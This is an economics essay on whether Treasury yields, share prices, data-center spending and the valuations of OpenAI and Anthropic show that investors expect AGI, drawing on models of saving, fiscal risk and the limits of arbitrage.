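The best reply to the 2026 model is that savers affect prices in proportion to their money, not their numbers, and people who can't buy shares usually have little to save. US workers earn roughly $12.6 trillion a year in wages and salaries. If they saved another 5% of that, they could buy about $630 billion of bonds a year. According to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026), the CBO expects a federal deficit of $2.2 trillion in 2030, so workers' extra savings would cover less than a third of the government's borrowing. Andrews and Farboodi add that Chow and colleagues' conclusions also hold in some models where people can't insure against every risk. For unequal gains to keep yields low, workers would have to save much more, or people with substantial savings, such as well-paid lawyers, would have to share their fears.

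### Safer government debt

The yield on a Treasury bond includes some compensation for the risk that the government will default or let inflation erode its debt. Hanno Lustig, with Kung and Paron, argues that AI could reduce this part of the yield by speeding up growth. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue grows slightly faster than the economy because higher incomes push people into higher tax brackets. Spending changes much less. The cost of Medicare depends mostly on how many people turn 65, and Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise with prices, not wages. By the CBO's rules of thumb, each extra dollar of revenue from faster growth comes with about eight cents of extra mandatory spending.

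The three economists estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%. An extra 0.5 points would raise it by $6.5 trillion. Blockworks' *The AI bull case for bonds* reports that in that case, revenue would reach 20.1% of GDP by 2055 and spending would fall to 18.9%. These estimates assume that faster growth raises real interest rates one for one in the long run. Without that assumption, the gains in value would be about twice as large.

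It is less clear how far yields would fall. Kung and Paron's article with Lustig gives a fall of 70 basis points in one place and 101 in another for the extra 0.1 percentage points of growth. The lower figure fits a 4% rise in value if the government's payments are about six years away on average. Using that figure, the nine-basis-point fall they found around each of 17 model releases would mean investors had raised their growth forecasts by about 0.2 percentage points in total. That is much easier to believe than the cut of 1.47 points over 30 releases that Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model implies.

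Investors seem to follow public finances. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, describes how Treasury bonds sell off after bad fiscal news, and says the premium investors pay for the bonds' safety has shrunk. Miller, Paron and Wachter (2025), in *Sovereign default and the decline in interest rates*, attribute the long decline in government yields to lower inflation and default risk, and suggest that default risk may have returned since the pandemic. If so, AI could lower yields by reducing that risk again.

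But faster growth may not improve the budget much. According to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026), the Budget Lab at Yale modeled a case in which the economy grows by 3.3% a year and labor's share of income falls. Revenue in 2030 would be $216 billion higher, about a tenth of that year's expected deficit. In the lab's most optimistic scenario, with strong productivity growth and no mass unemployment, federal debt stops rising as a share of the economy. Congress could also give up the extra revenue, as it did when it cut taxes in 2001 and 2003 after the surpluses of the late 1990s.

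Unequal gains would shrink the fiscal benefit further because, as Harris and colleagues point out, a shift of income from labor to capital could lower the average tax rate. So the more the future resembles Maresca's 2026 model, the less AI will do to make government debt safer.

Market data don't fit the fiscal explanation well either. Credit default swaps pay out if a borrower defaults, so their price should fall when default becomes less likely. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in the price of five-year swaps on US government debt around model releases. Yields on highly rated corporate bonds also fell around the releases that brought AGI closer. If the government alone had become a safer borrower, the gap between corporate and Treasury yields should have widened, but it didn't.

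Better public finances can remove only the part of the yield that compensates investors for fiscal risk. With the ordinary ten-year Treasury yielding about 5%, that part can't be more than a few percentage points. Removing it could offset the rise in yields from a belief that AI will raise growth by a point or two, but not from a firm belief in 30% growth.

### A savings glut

The rich save a larger share of their income than other people do. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, builds a model in which this lowers interest rates as AI spreads. AI takes over some of the work that people did, its owners receive the income, and they save much of it. With more money available to lend, interest rates fall. Once the economy has settled, the real interest rate is

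R = ρ / (1 + θW)

Here W is the owners' wealth, and θ measures how much they value wealth for its own sake. Caballero doesn't fit the model to data, but made-up numbers show how it works. If ρ is 4% and θW is one-third, the interest rate is 3%. If the owners' wealth triples, the rate falls to 2%. Workers do better in Caballero's model than in Maresca's 2026 model. Their share of income falls, but their wages rise because companies also invest in the ordinary equipment workers use.

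A savings glut could therefore make yields fall on good news about AI. But in the July 2026 version of Caballero's model, interest rates rise during the boom because companies invest heavily. Rates fall only after enough AI capital is in place. If investors lose their optimism too early, the economy returns to where it started.

Caballero suggests that yields fall around model releases because investors are learning about the end of this process. That is possible for long-term bonds, whose yields are roughly the average of the short-term rates investors expect. If investors expected a real rate of 5% for ten years and 2% for the next 20, a ten-year bond would yield about 5% and a 30-year bond about 3%. But on November 19 the 30-year real yield was higher than the ten-year yield, and the gap implied an average rate of about 3.4% in years 11 to 30. Investors often want extra return on long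 loans, which may hide some expected fall in rates. Still, these yields give no sign that investors expect a boom followed by much lower rates.

Caballero's model doesn't show that rates would stay low if the economy kept growing by 30% a year, either. After the model's transition, the economy is larger but has stopped growing, so the growth term in the Ramsey rule is zero. A savings glut could explain low rates after a one-time jump in output of this kind.

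### Saving for bad times

People also save more when their future income is uncertain, which economists call precautionary saving. Suppose a worker with a steady income sees a 5% chance each year that they will lose their job to AI and have to halve their spending. If σ is 1, an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to them after that loss. A safe dollar next year is therefore worth about 5% more to them today, and they would accept an interest rate about five points lower. About half of that reduction comes from lower expected spending and half from the risk itself.

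The investment company PIMCO thinks that many people may react this way. Its *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates* argues that AI could act as a "risk shock" even if it raises growth. The technology boom of the late 1990s raised incomes widely, whereas current share prices suggest that a smaller group will capture the gains from AI. Uncertainty can also lower interest rates by making companies postpone irreversible investments, although the rush to build data centers suggests that this effect is weak now.

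Fear of a disaster can raise or lower demand for safe bonds, depending on whether anyone would survive it. If AI caused a depression or a war, the survivors would be poor and would badly need the income from their bonds. People who fear that outcome therefore want safe bonds, which pushes yields down. Fear of extinction gives them no reason to want bonds. Andrews and Farboodi note that the mechanism in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), which involves survivable disasters, could raise the prices of bonds and shares together.

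Precautionary saving could keep interest rates low even if investors expect quite fast growth. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) calibrate a model in which expected long-term growth is about 7% a year, with a large risk that actual growth turns out very different. By the Ramsey rule with σ at 1, a rise in growth from 2% to 7% would raise the safe interest rate by five percentage points. In their model it rises by only about half a point, while the equity premium rises by about three points. If they are right, investors could expect growth to more than triple, and ordinary changes in government borrowing would be enough to mask the effect on the safe rate.

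Much more uncertainty is needed to keep interest rates low if investors expect 30% growth than if they expect 3%. If σ is 1 and annual growth follows a bell curve, uncertainty lowers the interest rate by roughly the variance of growth. To cancel the effect of a rise in expected growth from 2% to 3%, the standard deviation of annual growth would have to be about 10 percentage points. It would have to be about 29 points for a rise to 11%, and about 49 for a rise to 30%. In all three cases, spending would fall in about four years out of ten. Doubt about the long-run growth rate affects long-term bonds more strongly, which is another reason to prefer the ten-year yield as a guide to whether investors expect explosive growth.

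### Would people really save less?

Extinction risk raises interest rates only if people respond by saving less, and some may not. A retired couple with $5 million may already buy everything they want. Moving their money from bonds to other assets would be pointless, since extinction would make those worthless too. This objection weakens the argument that wealthy investors set prices, because they may be the people least likely to spend more. But rates would still rise if people who now save a tenth of their pay for retirement stopped doing so.

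Another objection is that money may buy better things in the future. Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, gives the example of television, which improved greatly as it became cheaper. If AI leads to a drug that adds ten healthy years to life, people might want to save for it even if they expected to be much richer by then. An extra dollar would be worth more to them in the future than it is now, so interest rates could fall.

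New goods created by AGI could keep an extra dollar valuable even to people who had become much richer, which would weaken the argument that low rates show disbelief in AGI. A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* accepts this but expects most investors to think otherwise. People who became several times richer would probably still value an extra dollar less, because they could already afford the new goods. On this view, low rates remain evidence, though not proof, that most investors don't expect AGI soon.

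Chow and colleagues have become more cautious about how general their argument is. In 2023 they wrote that faster expected growth means higher real rates in all the more elaborate theories they had in mind. The appendix to the June 2026 version of their paper, according to Andrews and Farboodi, lists models in which rates could stay flat or fall. In some, people don't plan ahead, or new kinds of goods keep appearing. In others, people judge their spending against a standard that rises with everyone else's, so an extra dollar doesn't become less valuable to them as the economy grows.

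The economist Tyler Cowen's "Third Law" is that "all propositions about real interest rates are wrong". Halperin also cites it, according to *VIP Basil Halperin*. Yet Cowen gives a reason to expect AGI to raise real interest rates. AGI would be like the arrival of billions of new workers, and equipping them could plausibly increase investment by 5% or more of US GDP. Saving probably wouldn't rise as much in the short run, so companies would have to compete for funds.

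That argument depends on companies' spending, which is already rising, and not on how households feel about becoming rich. In Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026), an investment manager put spending on the AI build-out at $750 billion to $850 billion a year, about half of the increase that Cowen describes. Any force that keeps yields low has to outweigh the borrowing behind this spending as well as the effect of expected growth.

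### Telling the explanations apart

We can't tell from real yields alone which explanation is right, but other prices could help. The equity premium should rise sharply if worried workers can buy only bonds, and by less if investors in general are being cautious. Nobody can observe this premium directly, because it depends on the return investors expect from shares. Comparing Treasury bonds with other safe bonds is easier. If AI is improving the government's finances, yields should fall mainly on Treasuries, while extra saving should lower yields on all safe bonds.

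Inflation expectations are most useful for testing the fiscal explanation, since most of the other models don't include inflation. If good news about AI makes the government less likely to inflate away its debt, it should lower expected inflation. Andrews and Farboodi found that expected inflation, as implied by bond yields, fell at all maturities around the releases that pushed the AGI date back. Around the releases that brought the date closer, they found only weak evidence of a fall, and only at the longest maturities. This is nearly the opposite of what the fiscal explanation predicts.

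The table shows what each explanation predicts if investors come to expect faster AI progress. Where a model doesn't include share prices, its entry for them is the most natural extension of its reasoning.

| Explanation | Real yields | Inflation expectations | Share prices | Equity premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares the gains (Chow and colleagues) | Rise a lot | No prediction | Unclear, since profits and interest rates both rise | Little change |
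| Households race to own capital (Maresca, 2025) | One-year rates rise to 10–16% | No prediction | Probably rise | Falls, because owners accept lower ordinary returns |
| Many workers can buy only bonds (Maresca, 2026) | Safe rate falls to near zero; long-term yields fall slightly | No prediction | Probably rise | Rises from 6% to over 20% |
| Government debt becomes safer (Lustig with Kung and Paron) | Fall, mainly on Treasuries | Fall | Probably rise | No prediction |
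| The rich save more (Caballero) | Rise during the boom, then fall below their old level | No prediction | Rise, then partly fall back | No prediction |
| People save as a precaution (Wachter and Wachter) | Rise by about half a point | No prediction | Unclear | Rises by about 3 points |
| *What happened around releases that brought AGI closer* (Andrews and Farboodi) | Fell | Little change, with a possible fall at the longest maturities | Mostly normal | Not measured |

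## What share prices and AI investment imply

Most people who want to bet on AI buy shares in technology companies without considering Treasury bonds. Anthropic's shares first traded publicly on November 19, 2026, and closed 17% above their offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Shareholders clearly expect a lot from AI. It is much harder to tell whether they expect AGI, because a share is a claim on one company's profits, and AGI could wipe out the profits of a company that helped to build it.

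### Why AGI might not raise share prices

A share is worth whatever investors will pay today for the company's future payments to its owners. In the simplest formula, the company pays D per share next year, its payments grow at a constant rate g, and investors require a return of r. The price is then

P = D / (r − g)

The return investors require is the safe interest rate plus some compensation for risk. If a company will pay $4 per share next year, its payments grow by 3% a year and investors require a 7% return, a share costs $100.

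Now suppose investors come to believe that AI will make the whole economy, including this company, grow two percentage points faster. By the Ramsey rule with σ at 1, the safe interest rate also rises by two points. The two changes cancel out, and the share still costs $100. Other assumptions give very different prices:

| What investors expect from AI | Required return | Growth in payments | Share price |
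|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 7% | 3% | $100 |
| The economy and the company both grow two points faster | 9% | 5% | $100 |
| The economy grows two points faster, but other companies get all the extra profit | 9% | 3% | $67 |
| The economy grows two points faster, and the company four points faster | 9% | 7% | $200 |
| No extra growth, and a 1% chance of human extinction each year | 8% | 3% | $80 |

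If σ is 2, as Andrews and Farboodi assume, the safe rate rises by four percentage points instead of two, and faster growth for everyone lowers the price to $67. The formula shows how investors with the same forecast of economic growth could pay $67 for one company and $200 for another, but it is too crude for a real valuation because no company can outgrow the economy forever.

It is unclear which companies will get the profits, and even the AI developers may not get large ones. Halperin told Roytburg that competition between OpenAI and Anthropic could leave them like Uber and Lyft, which make money but are much less profitable than Google or Apple. Investors already seem to distinguish between likely winners and losers. According to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025), the average correlation between the share prices of the largest AI spenders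 fell from 80% to 20% in the second half of 2025.

### Nvidia and the software companies

Nvidia's 2% fall after Jensen Huang declared AGI in September 2026 shows how little we can infer from one share price. On the same day, the data center company CoreWeave rose 15%, and SoftBank, which has a large stake in OpenAI, rose 2%. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that these gains were the market's real response, because OpenAI's new model had put it ahead of its rivals for the first time in about a year. He thinks traders sell Nvidia shares to fund purchases like these. Two weeks earlier, Nvidia had reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion, up 106% in a year, and Luria said "nobody believes it can continue".

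Luria's explanation fits all three price changes, but so would many others. The market had been closed for a long weekend, and 2% is not a large daily move for a technology share. Even if Luria is right, investors were responding to a good model from OpenAI, which doesn't mean they believed Huang.

The fall in software shares in early 2026 is more informative, because it happened when investors worried that AI would work too well. In February, Citrini Research published an essay written as a memo from June 2028. In it, companies replace white-collar workers with AI, the workers spend less, and companies respond by automating more. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* quotes The Economist's report that software shares were a third below their peak of the previous year. IBM's shares fell 13% on February 23.

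The essay probably didn't cause most of the fall. Some of it may have come before February, since the peak was in 2025, and new tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code had given investors a separate reason to worry. The Kent Clark Center calls the essay one catalyst. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had barely changed since the end of 2025, so gains in other shares must have offset the losses in software. Investors therefore seem to have changed their minds more about who will profit from AI than about economic growth.

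A loss of a third also doesn't require extreme beliefs. In the formula above, the price falls from $100 to $67 if investors cut their growth forecast for a company's payments from 3% to 1%. The essay's economics were shaky too. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that income has to go somewhere, so the economy can't run out of spending just because workers earn less. Anil Kashyap, one of the finance experts the Kent Clark Center polled, thought the scenario had large organizations changing "way, way more quickly than is plausible". Asked whether an AI productivity boom would substantially reduce the value of companies with many white-collar employees, 61% of the panel were uncertain, 29% disagreed and 10% agreed, with answers weighted by confidence.

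Halperin's other conclusion, that shareholders look many years ahead, seems right. Software companies were still earning money in February, but investors sold the shares because of what AI might do to those earnings later. It's therefore hard to argue that the stock market ignores AI progress.

### Analysts keep underestimating AI spending

Analysts have repeatedly expected the AI boom to slow sooner than it did. This is clearest in their forecasts of the largest technology companies' capital spending, most of which now goes to data centers and the chips inside them.

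| Year | What analysts expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Growth of about 20% | Growth of more than 50% |
| 2025 | Growth of about 20% | Growth of more than 50% |
| 2026 | $527 billion, as of December 2025 | $720–740 billion planned, as of October 2026 |

The forecasts and the first two results are from Goldman Sachs. The latest plans are from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) and cover only Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. The two groups of companies may differ slightly, but not by enough to explain a gap of about $200 billion. Analysts had also expected annual growth to slow to 25% by the end of 2026, but it was 84% in the third quarter.

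Analysts could have forecast AI investment more accurately without any special insight into AI. In December 2025, Goldman Sachs noted that spending in earlier technology booms had reached a larger share of GDP, which left room for as much as $200 billion more than analysts expected. That would have brought the total to $727 billion, in the middle of the range the companies now plan to spend.

Analysts may again be underestimating AI spending. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) gives a consensus forecast that the five largest companies will spend $5.3 trillion by 2030. If that total covers 2026 to 2030, and the companies spend about $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027, as Wachter and Wachter project, they would spend an average of only about $1.15 trillion a year from 2028 to 2030. Spending would almost stop growing in 2028. The research firm TrendForce, however, has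 raised its forecast of growth in 2027 from 50% to 60%, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

These errors are evidence about analysts' expectations, which investors may not share. In 2025 the average AI infrastructure share in Goldman Sachs' basket returned 44%, while analysts raised their forecasts of those companies' profits by only 9%, so investors paid about a third more for each dollar of forecast profit. They may have noticed that the forecasts were too low, or they may have been too optimistic. Spending is also an input, so a company that spends twice as much as expected on data centers surprises analysts even if the data centers turn out not to be useful.

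### What would justify the spending?

Wachter and Wachter tried to work out what managers must believe about AI to spend this much. In 2022, before the boom, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $155 billion on capital investment. The paper assumes that this spending only replaced what wore out and that the companies' equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, so they owned about $620 billion of equipment.

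In the model, if AI becomes m times as productive, companies want m times as much equipment. Between 2024 and 2027 they have to pay for a year's wear on the old equipment, for the expansion, and for three years' wear on the larger stock:

Spending = $620 billion × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75m)

Actual and projected spending for the four years totals $2,452 billion, which makes m about 2.7. If managers are not wasting money, they must therefore think AI has become at least 2.7 times as productive.

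The AI sector started at only about 3% of the economy, so the increase on its own adds about 5% to GDP by 2030, or 0.8 percentage points a year. This is more than most people expect from AI, and far more than Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points, but it is nowhere near the growth that transformative AI would bring. Record spending on data centers is therefore compatible with expecting quite ordinary growth.

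Wachter and Wachter's larger numbers depend on further assumptions. They suppose that AI has a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold jump in 2029 and again in 2030. One more jump would leave GDP about 20% higher, and two would leave it 58% higher. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, so the spending data aren't evidence for those two scenarios.

The paper's long-run growth rate of about 7% a year comes from share prices. In May 2026, dividends on US shares were worth 1.06% of their price. If investors require a real return of almost 8%, with 2.7% from safe bonds and 5% for risk, the constant-growth formula implies that they expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. The paper then treats this as the growth rate of the AI sector, which eventually dominates the economy. But nobody can observe how much extra return investors require for risk. If it is 3% instead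 of 5%, the implied growth rate is only 4.6%. Companies also return money to shareholders by buying back shares, and if that is worth another 1.5% a year, the original 7% falls to about 5%. If shares are overpriced, the formula will also overstate future growth.

Managers could also be mistaken. Wachter and Wachter point out that companies in a winner-take-all race each invest as if they will win, so together they build more than the market needs. They therefore repeated the calculation for each company as though it expected to be the only survivor. The required productivity gain ranged from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle, so rivalry alone doesn't explain the spending, though general overoptimism still could.

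### What the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic assume

AI companies' revenue has grown even faster than spending on data centers. Anthropic earned $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier (The Straits Times, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026). By November its annualized revenue was $81 billion, although its filing warned that growth may slow (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, 2026). OpenAI's annualized revenue was close to $70 billion when it sought new funding in October (Dina, *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*, 2026). Seven weeks earlier, *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (PYMNTS, 2026) had put it at just over $40 billion, so either sales jumped or the two reports count revenue differently.

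| Company | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2026 | $1.4 trillion (sought) | Nearly $70 billion | About 20 |
| Anthropic, November 19, 2026 | $1.3–1.7 trillion | $81 billion | 16–21 |

Anthropic's valuation is a range because reports imply different share counts. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) valued the company at up to $1.02 trillion before the sale, which implies about 13 billion shares. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) put it above $2 trillion at the opening price of $111.50, which implies about 18 billion. The higher count probably includes shares that the company has promised to employees and others but not yet issued.

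Such prices could make sense without AGI. Suppose a buyer at the higher valuation wants a return of 15% a year for ten years. Anthropic would have to be worth about $7 trillion in 2036. If investors in 2036 pay 25 times annual profit, and the company keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, it would need annual revenue of about $1.1 trillion. That is 14 times its current revenue, which means growing 30% a year. It is also less than 4% of today's US GDP. Such growth would be extraordinary for a company, but the economy as a whole could still grow at its usual rate.

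Earlier investors seem to have underestimated Anthropic. According to *Valuing AI*, by the investor Jeremy Grantham (2026), the company was valued at $350 billion in January, or 76 times its 2025 revenue. That looked absurdly expensive, but by November it was valued at about four or five times as much, and its price had fallen relative to its revenue. This is evidence that the January price was too low only if the November price is about right.

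### The case that AI shares are overpriced

Grantham believes that US shares are in a bubble. GMO, Grantham's investment firm, defines a bubble as a price two standard deviations above its long-term trend after inflation, and has studied more than 300 of them. In large developed stock markets, prices always fell all the way back to the trend, as they did after 1929, 1972 and 2000. The only exception so far is the US bubble that peaked in December 2021. Shares fell by 25% in 2022 before, in Grantham's account, the release of ChatGPT cut the decline short.

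In the second half of Grantham's essay, the financial historian Edward Chancellor uses the cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio, which divides share prices by average profits over the previous ten years. The ratio for the US market was 40 in January 2026. It has averaged 17.6 since 1880 and has exceeded 40 only around the peak of the internet bubble, when it reached 43.5. If profits stayed the same and the ratio returned to its average, share prices would fall by 56%.

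Official bodies had already given similar warnings. In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that share prices looked stretched, especially for technology companies focused on AI. US shares were about as expensive relative to past profits as they were at the peak of the internet bubble, though they looked less extreme relative to expected profits. The same month, Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, said that valuations were approaching those of the internet boom.

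GMO has been right about this before. In January 2000 it predicted that US shares would lose 1.9% a year after inflation over the next decade, and they lost 3.5% a year. The scale of investment also supports the warnings. Goldman Sachs calculated that spending of $700 billion in 2026 would match the peak of the late-1990s telecommunications boom as a share of GDP, and the companies now plan to spend more. S&P Global finds that investment is also higher relative to wear on existing equipment than it was in the internet boom, but that the financing is not yet as fragile. Some of the AI companies look more exposed. Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in spending commitments and lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, although much of that loss was a one-off charge.

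The main weakness of the price-to-earnings ratio is that it relies on past profits. A ten-year average is a poor guide to a company like Nvidia, whose revenue doubled in the past year. GMO's test avoids that problem but gives no date, so it can't easily be proved wrong. Chancellor's hunch that the investment boom might be close to its end was mistaken, and investment plans for 2026 have since risen by about $90 billion. Chancellor also estimated AI's total revenue for the year at less than $50 billion, but Anthropic alone is now bringing in revenue at a much higher rate.

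Share prices haven't crashed, but they haven't proved the optimists right either. Stan reports that major US indexes fell to seven-month lows on worries about AI on the day of Anthropic's debut. The Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* mentions several shocks to the industry that month, including a backlash against AI in the midterm elections and Huang's removal as head of Nvidia. Investors also worried that rising interest rates would make it too expensive for data center companies to borrow. Rates could rise further if AI succeeds and growth speeds up.

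### Overpriced shares and underpriced progress

AI shares can be overpriced even if investors underestimate AI progress. Suppose an AI company will have revenue of $3 trillion in 2035 if AGI arrives and $1 trillion if it doesn't. Investors give AGI a 10% chance and expect the company to keep 30% of its revenue as profit, so they expect a profit of $360 billion. If the evidence actually supports a 40% chance of AGI, but competition will hold profits to 10% of revenue, the right forecast is $180 billion. The investors would then be paying about twice what the shares are worth, despite being much too skeptical about AGI.

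The internet also grew very fast and went on to change most industries, but telecommunications companies built far too much fiber-optic cable for it. In 2000, they justified their huge investments by claiming that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, which is more than 12-fold growth in a year. Andrew Odlyzko and a colleague at AT&T Labs found that it was doubling every year. The Nasdaq index, dominated by technology companies, lost nearly 80% of its value. Amazon's shares fell by more than 90% before the company became one of the most valuable in the world. Unlike the claimed growth in internet traffic, Anthropic's 12-fold growth is in its accounts, but it could stop long before the company has met its spending commitments.

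Grantham calls AI perhaps the most impressive innovation in a century and finds the argument that superintelligent AI would kill everyone "very persuasive". He also argues that investors hardly ever try to predict important changes and simply extrapolate current conditions. If he is right, today's high share prices reflect a few years of record profits, and investors may have given almost no thought to AGI.

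### AI shares as insurance

Fear of AI could also make AI shares expensive. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Andrew Chen of the Federal Reserve Board models investors who buy AI shares as insurance against losing their livelihoods. In his model, each year brings a small chance of a sudden advance in AI that raises the economy's total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. The advance also more than triples AI companies' dividends, while other companies' rise by 20%.

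The household in the model values an extra dollar about three times as much after losing a quarter of its consumption. AI shares pay out most in that situation, so people will accept a poor average return on them, just as they buy fire insurance even though the average customer loses money on it.

| Annual chance of the advance | Price of AI shares per $1 of dividends | Price of other shares per $1 of dividends |
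|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10.40 | $9.80 |
| 0.5% | $15.50 | $11.10 |
| 1% | $26.50 | $13.30 |

A 1% annual chance of such an advance is enough to make AI shares twice as expensive as others. If the advance also has a 20% chance of killing everyone, their price falls from $26.50 to $20.50, because the shares are worthless as insurance if nobody survives to collect. So high AI share prices could come from investors who think the advance is very unlikely but would be very bad for them.

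In Wachter and Wachter's model, by contrast, AI shares do well when everyone is already richer and an extra dollar matters less, so investors demand a higher return for holding them. The typical shareholder gains from AI in this model and loses in Chen's. Chen's assumption is harder to accept because, as with Maresca's 2026 model, the workers with the most to fear have little money to invest.

Chen chose the model's numbers for illustration and did not estimate them. The supporting evidence is also thin. The Nasdaq has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but it includes many companies that have little to do with AI, and part of the difference reflects faster profit growth. AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper and, Chen reports, made minor mathematical errors.

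In the model, AI shares carry a large premium only because ordinary investors can't buy the private companies that would gain the most. This can be tested, because the premium should shrink as those companies go public. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares in November, between 5% and 8% of the company, and OpenAI plans to follow in 2027. Sam Altman said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeds supply, which one would expect equally if people were buying them as insurance or if there were a bubble.

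## Why informed investors may not correct the price

If investors are underpricing AI progress, better-informed investors should be profiting by betting on it, and their bets should be correcting the price. Chow and colleagues estimated how much money was at stake. When they wrote, private investors held about $17 trillion of US Treasury debt, which would lose roughly 4% of its value for each percentage point that yields rose. A three-point rise would cost those investors about $2 trillion. Even if yields rose only on bonds with more than ten years left, the loss would be about $1 trillion. Traders who had bet against the bonds would gain part of what those investors lost.

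Investors sometimes work out quickly what news means. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, they seem to have identified the company responsible before officials released any conclusive evidence. In 1954, shares in lithium producers rose by 461% after the United States announced hydrogen bomb tests, and the economist Armen Alchian correctly inferred that the bombs contained lithium. Chow and colleagues cite both cases in support of efficient markets. But unlike investors betting on AGI, these investors could tell which shares to trade and didn't have to wait decades to be proved right.

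### Why wrong prices can last

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) why prices can't reflect all available information. Research costs money, and if prices already reflected everything, nobody could profit from it. Nobody would then pay for research, and prices would stop reflecting its findings. Prices therefore have to be wrong by enough for investors to recover what they spend on research. A fund that manages $1 billion and spends $10 million a year studying AI has to beat the market by 1% a year to cover that cost.

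This explains small errors much better than an error worth $1 trillion. Anyone can also read the basic evidence about AI, such as METR's time horizons, for free. Working out what it implies for the economy in 2040 is harder, but a large bank could easily afford to try.

*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) explains how large pricing errors can last. In textbooks, arbitrage means buying something in one market and selling it for more in another, with no risk and no money of one's own. In practice, it nearly always takes capital and involves risk, and a small number of specialists do most of it with other people's money. Their clients can't easily tell a bad manager from a good one whose bet hasn't paid off yet, so they judge managers by recent returns.

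Informed traders can have the least money to invest when the price is most wrong, because clients may withdraw their money after a loss. Suppose a manager invests $100 million of clients' money in an asset that is worth twice its price, and the price then falls by 20%. The asset is now an even better bargain, but the clients see a loss of $20 million and withdraw $30 million of what remains. The manager has to sell when they would most like to buy, and the sale pushes the price down further.

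The same problem also lets prices stay too high. A fund that bets against AI shares it considers overpriced will lose clients if the shares keep rising. So limits to arbitrage can explain why a wrong price lasts, but they aren't evidence that investors underestimate AI rather than overestimate it.

### Waiting for AGI

The investors who bet against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis had to wait up to three years for a payoff. Aaron Brown, a former head of financial market research at AQR Capital Management, notes that they paid to keep their bets open throughout, and that Michael Burry's clients nearly forced him to abandon his. A manager who expects AGI in ten years would need much more patient clients, who would have little evidence for judging the bet in the meantime, because a decade of ordinary growth is compatible with both fast and slow AI progress.

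Most people also couldn't buy the most obvious investments, shares in the leading AI companies. Anthropic's weren't available to the public until November 2026, and OpenAI's still aren't. Private companies are also hard to bet against, so their valuations mostly reflect the views of optimistic investors. But wealthy specialists could still invest in these companies, and limited access to shares can't explain low bond yields, since anyone can trade Treasury bonds.

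Investors who agree that AGI is coming may still disagree about which companies will profit from it. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) describes one of the most committed believers in fast AI progress, who backs Anthropic but expects Nvidia to lose its advantage over competitors. Another believer might expect Nvidia to keep its profits and competition to destroy Anthropic's. If they trade against each other, their shared belief about AGI has little effect on either price.

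### Betting against bonds

Betting against bonds avoids having to pick companies. Chow and colleagues suggested short-selling LTPZ, a fund that holds long-term inflation-protected Treasury bonds, which means borrowing its shares, selling them and buying them back later. The fund has a duration of 20 years, so its price falls by about 20% for each percentage point that yields rise. If real yields rose by three points, the fund would lose roughly 60% and the short seller would gain that much.

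That first-order estimate overstates the loss, because each further rise in yields reduces the price by a percentage of its already lower level. For a single payment due in 20 years, a rise in yields from 1.6% to 4.6% would cut the price by 44%.

The 30-year real yield rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.75% on March 31, 2026. A rise of 1.15 points would lower the fund's price by 23% under the first-order rule, or by 20% under the more exact calculation. But the short seller also owes the lender everything the bonds earn, including the inflation adjustment, though the short seller earns interest on the cash from the sale. The estimate below uses averages of 2.2% for the bonds' real yield, 3% for inflation and 4.6% for the return on cash.

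| Over three and a quarter years | Gain or loss per $100 sold |
|---|---|
| Fall in the bonds' price | +$20 |
| Real interest owed | −$7 |
| Inflation owed | −$10 |
| Interest earned on cash | +$15 |
| Total, before the fee for borrowing the shares | +$18 |

By November 19, when the yield was 3.24%, the gain would have been about $25. Over nearly the same period, the S&P 500 rose about 90%, so someone who expected fast AI progress would have done much better with an ordinary index fund.

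The date of the trade also mattered a lot. The yield averaged 2.48% in October 2023 and 2.52% in February 2026, so someone who sold bonds short at the start of that period would have gained less than 1% from price changes in over two years. A short seller could try to make more by borrowing, but if they sold $5 of bonds for every $1 of their own money, a one-percentage-point fall in yields would lose them all of that money.

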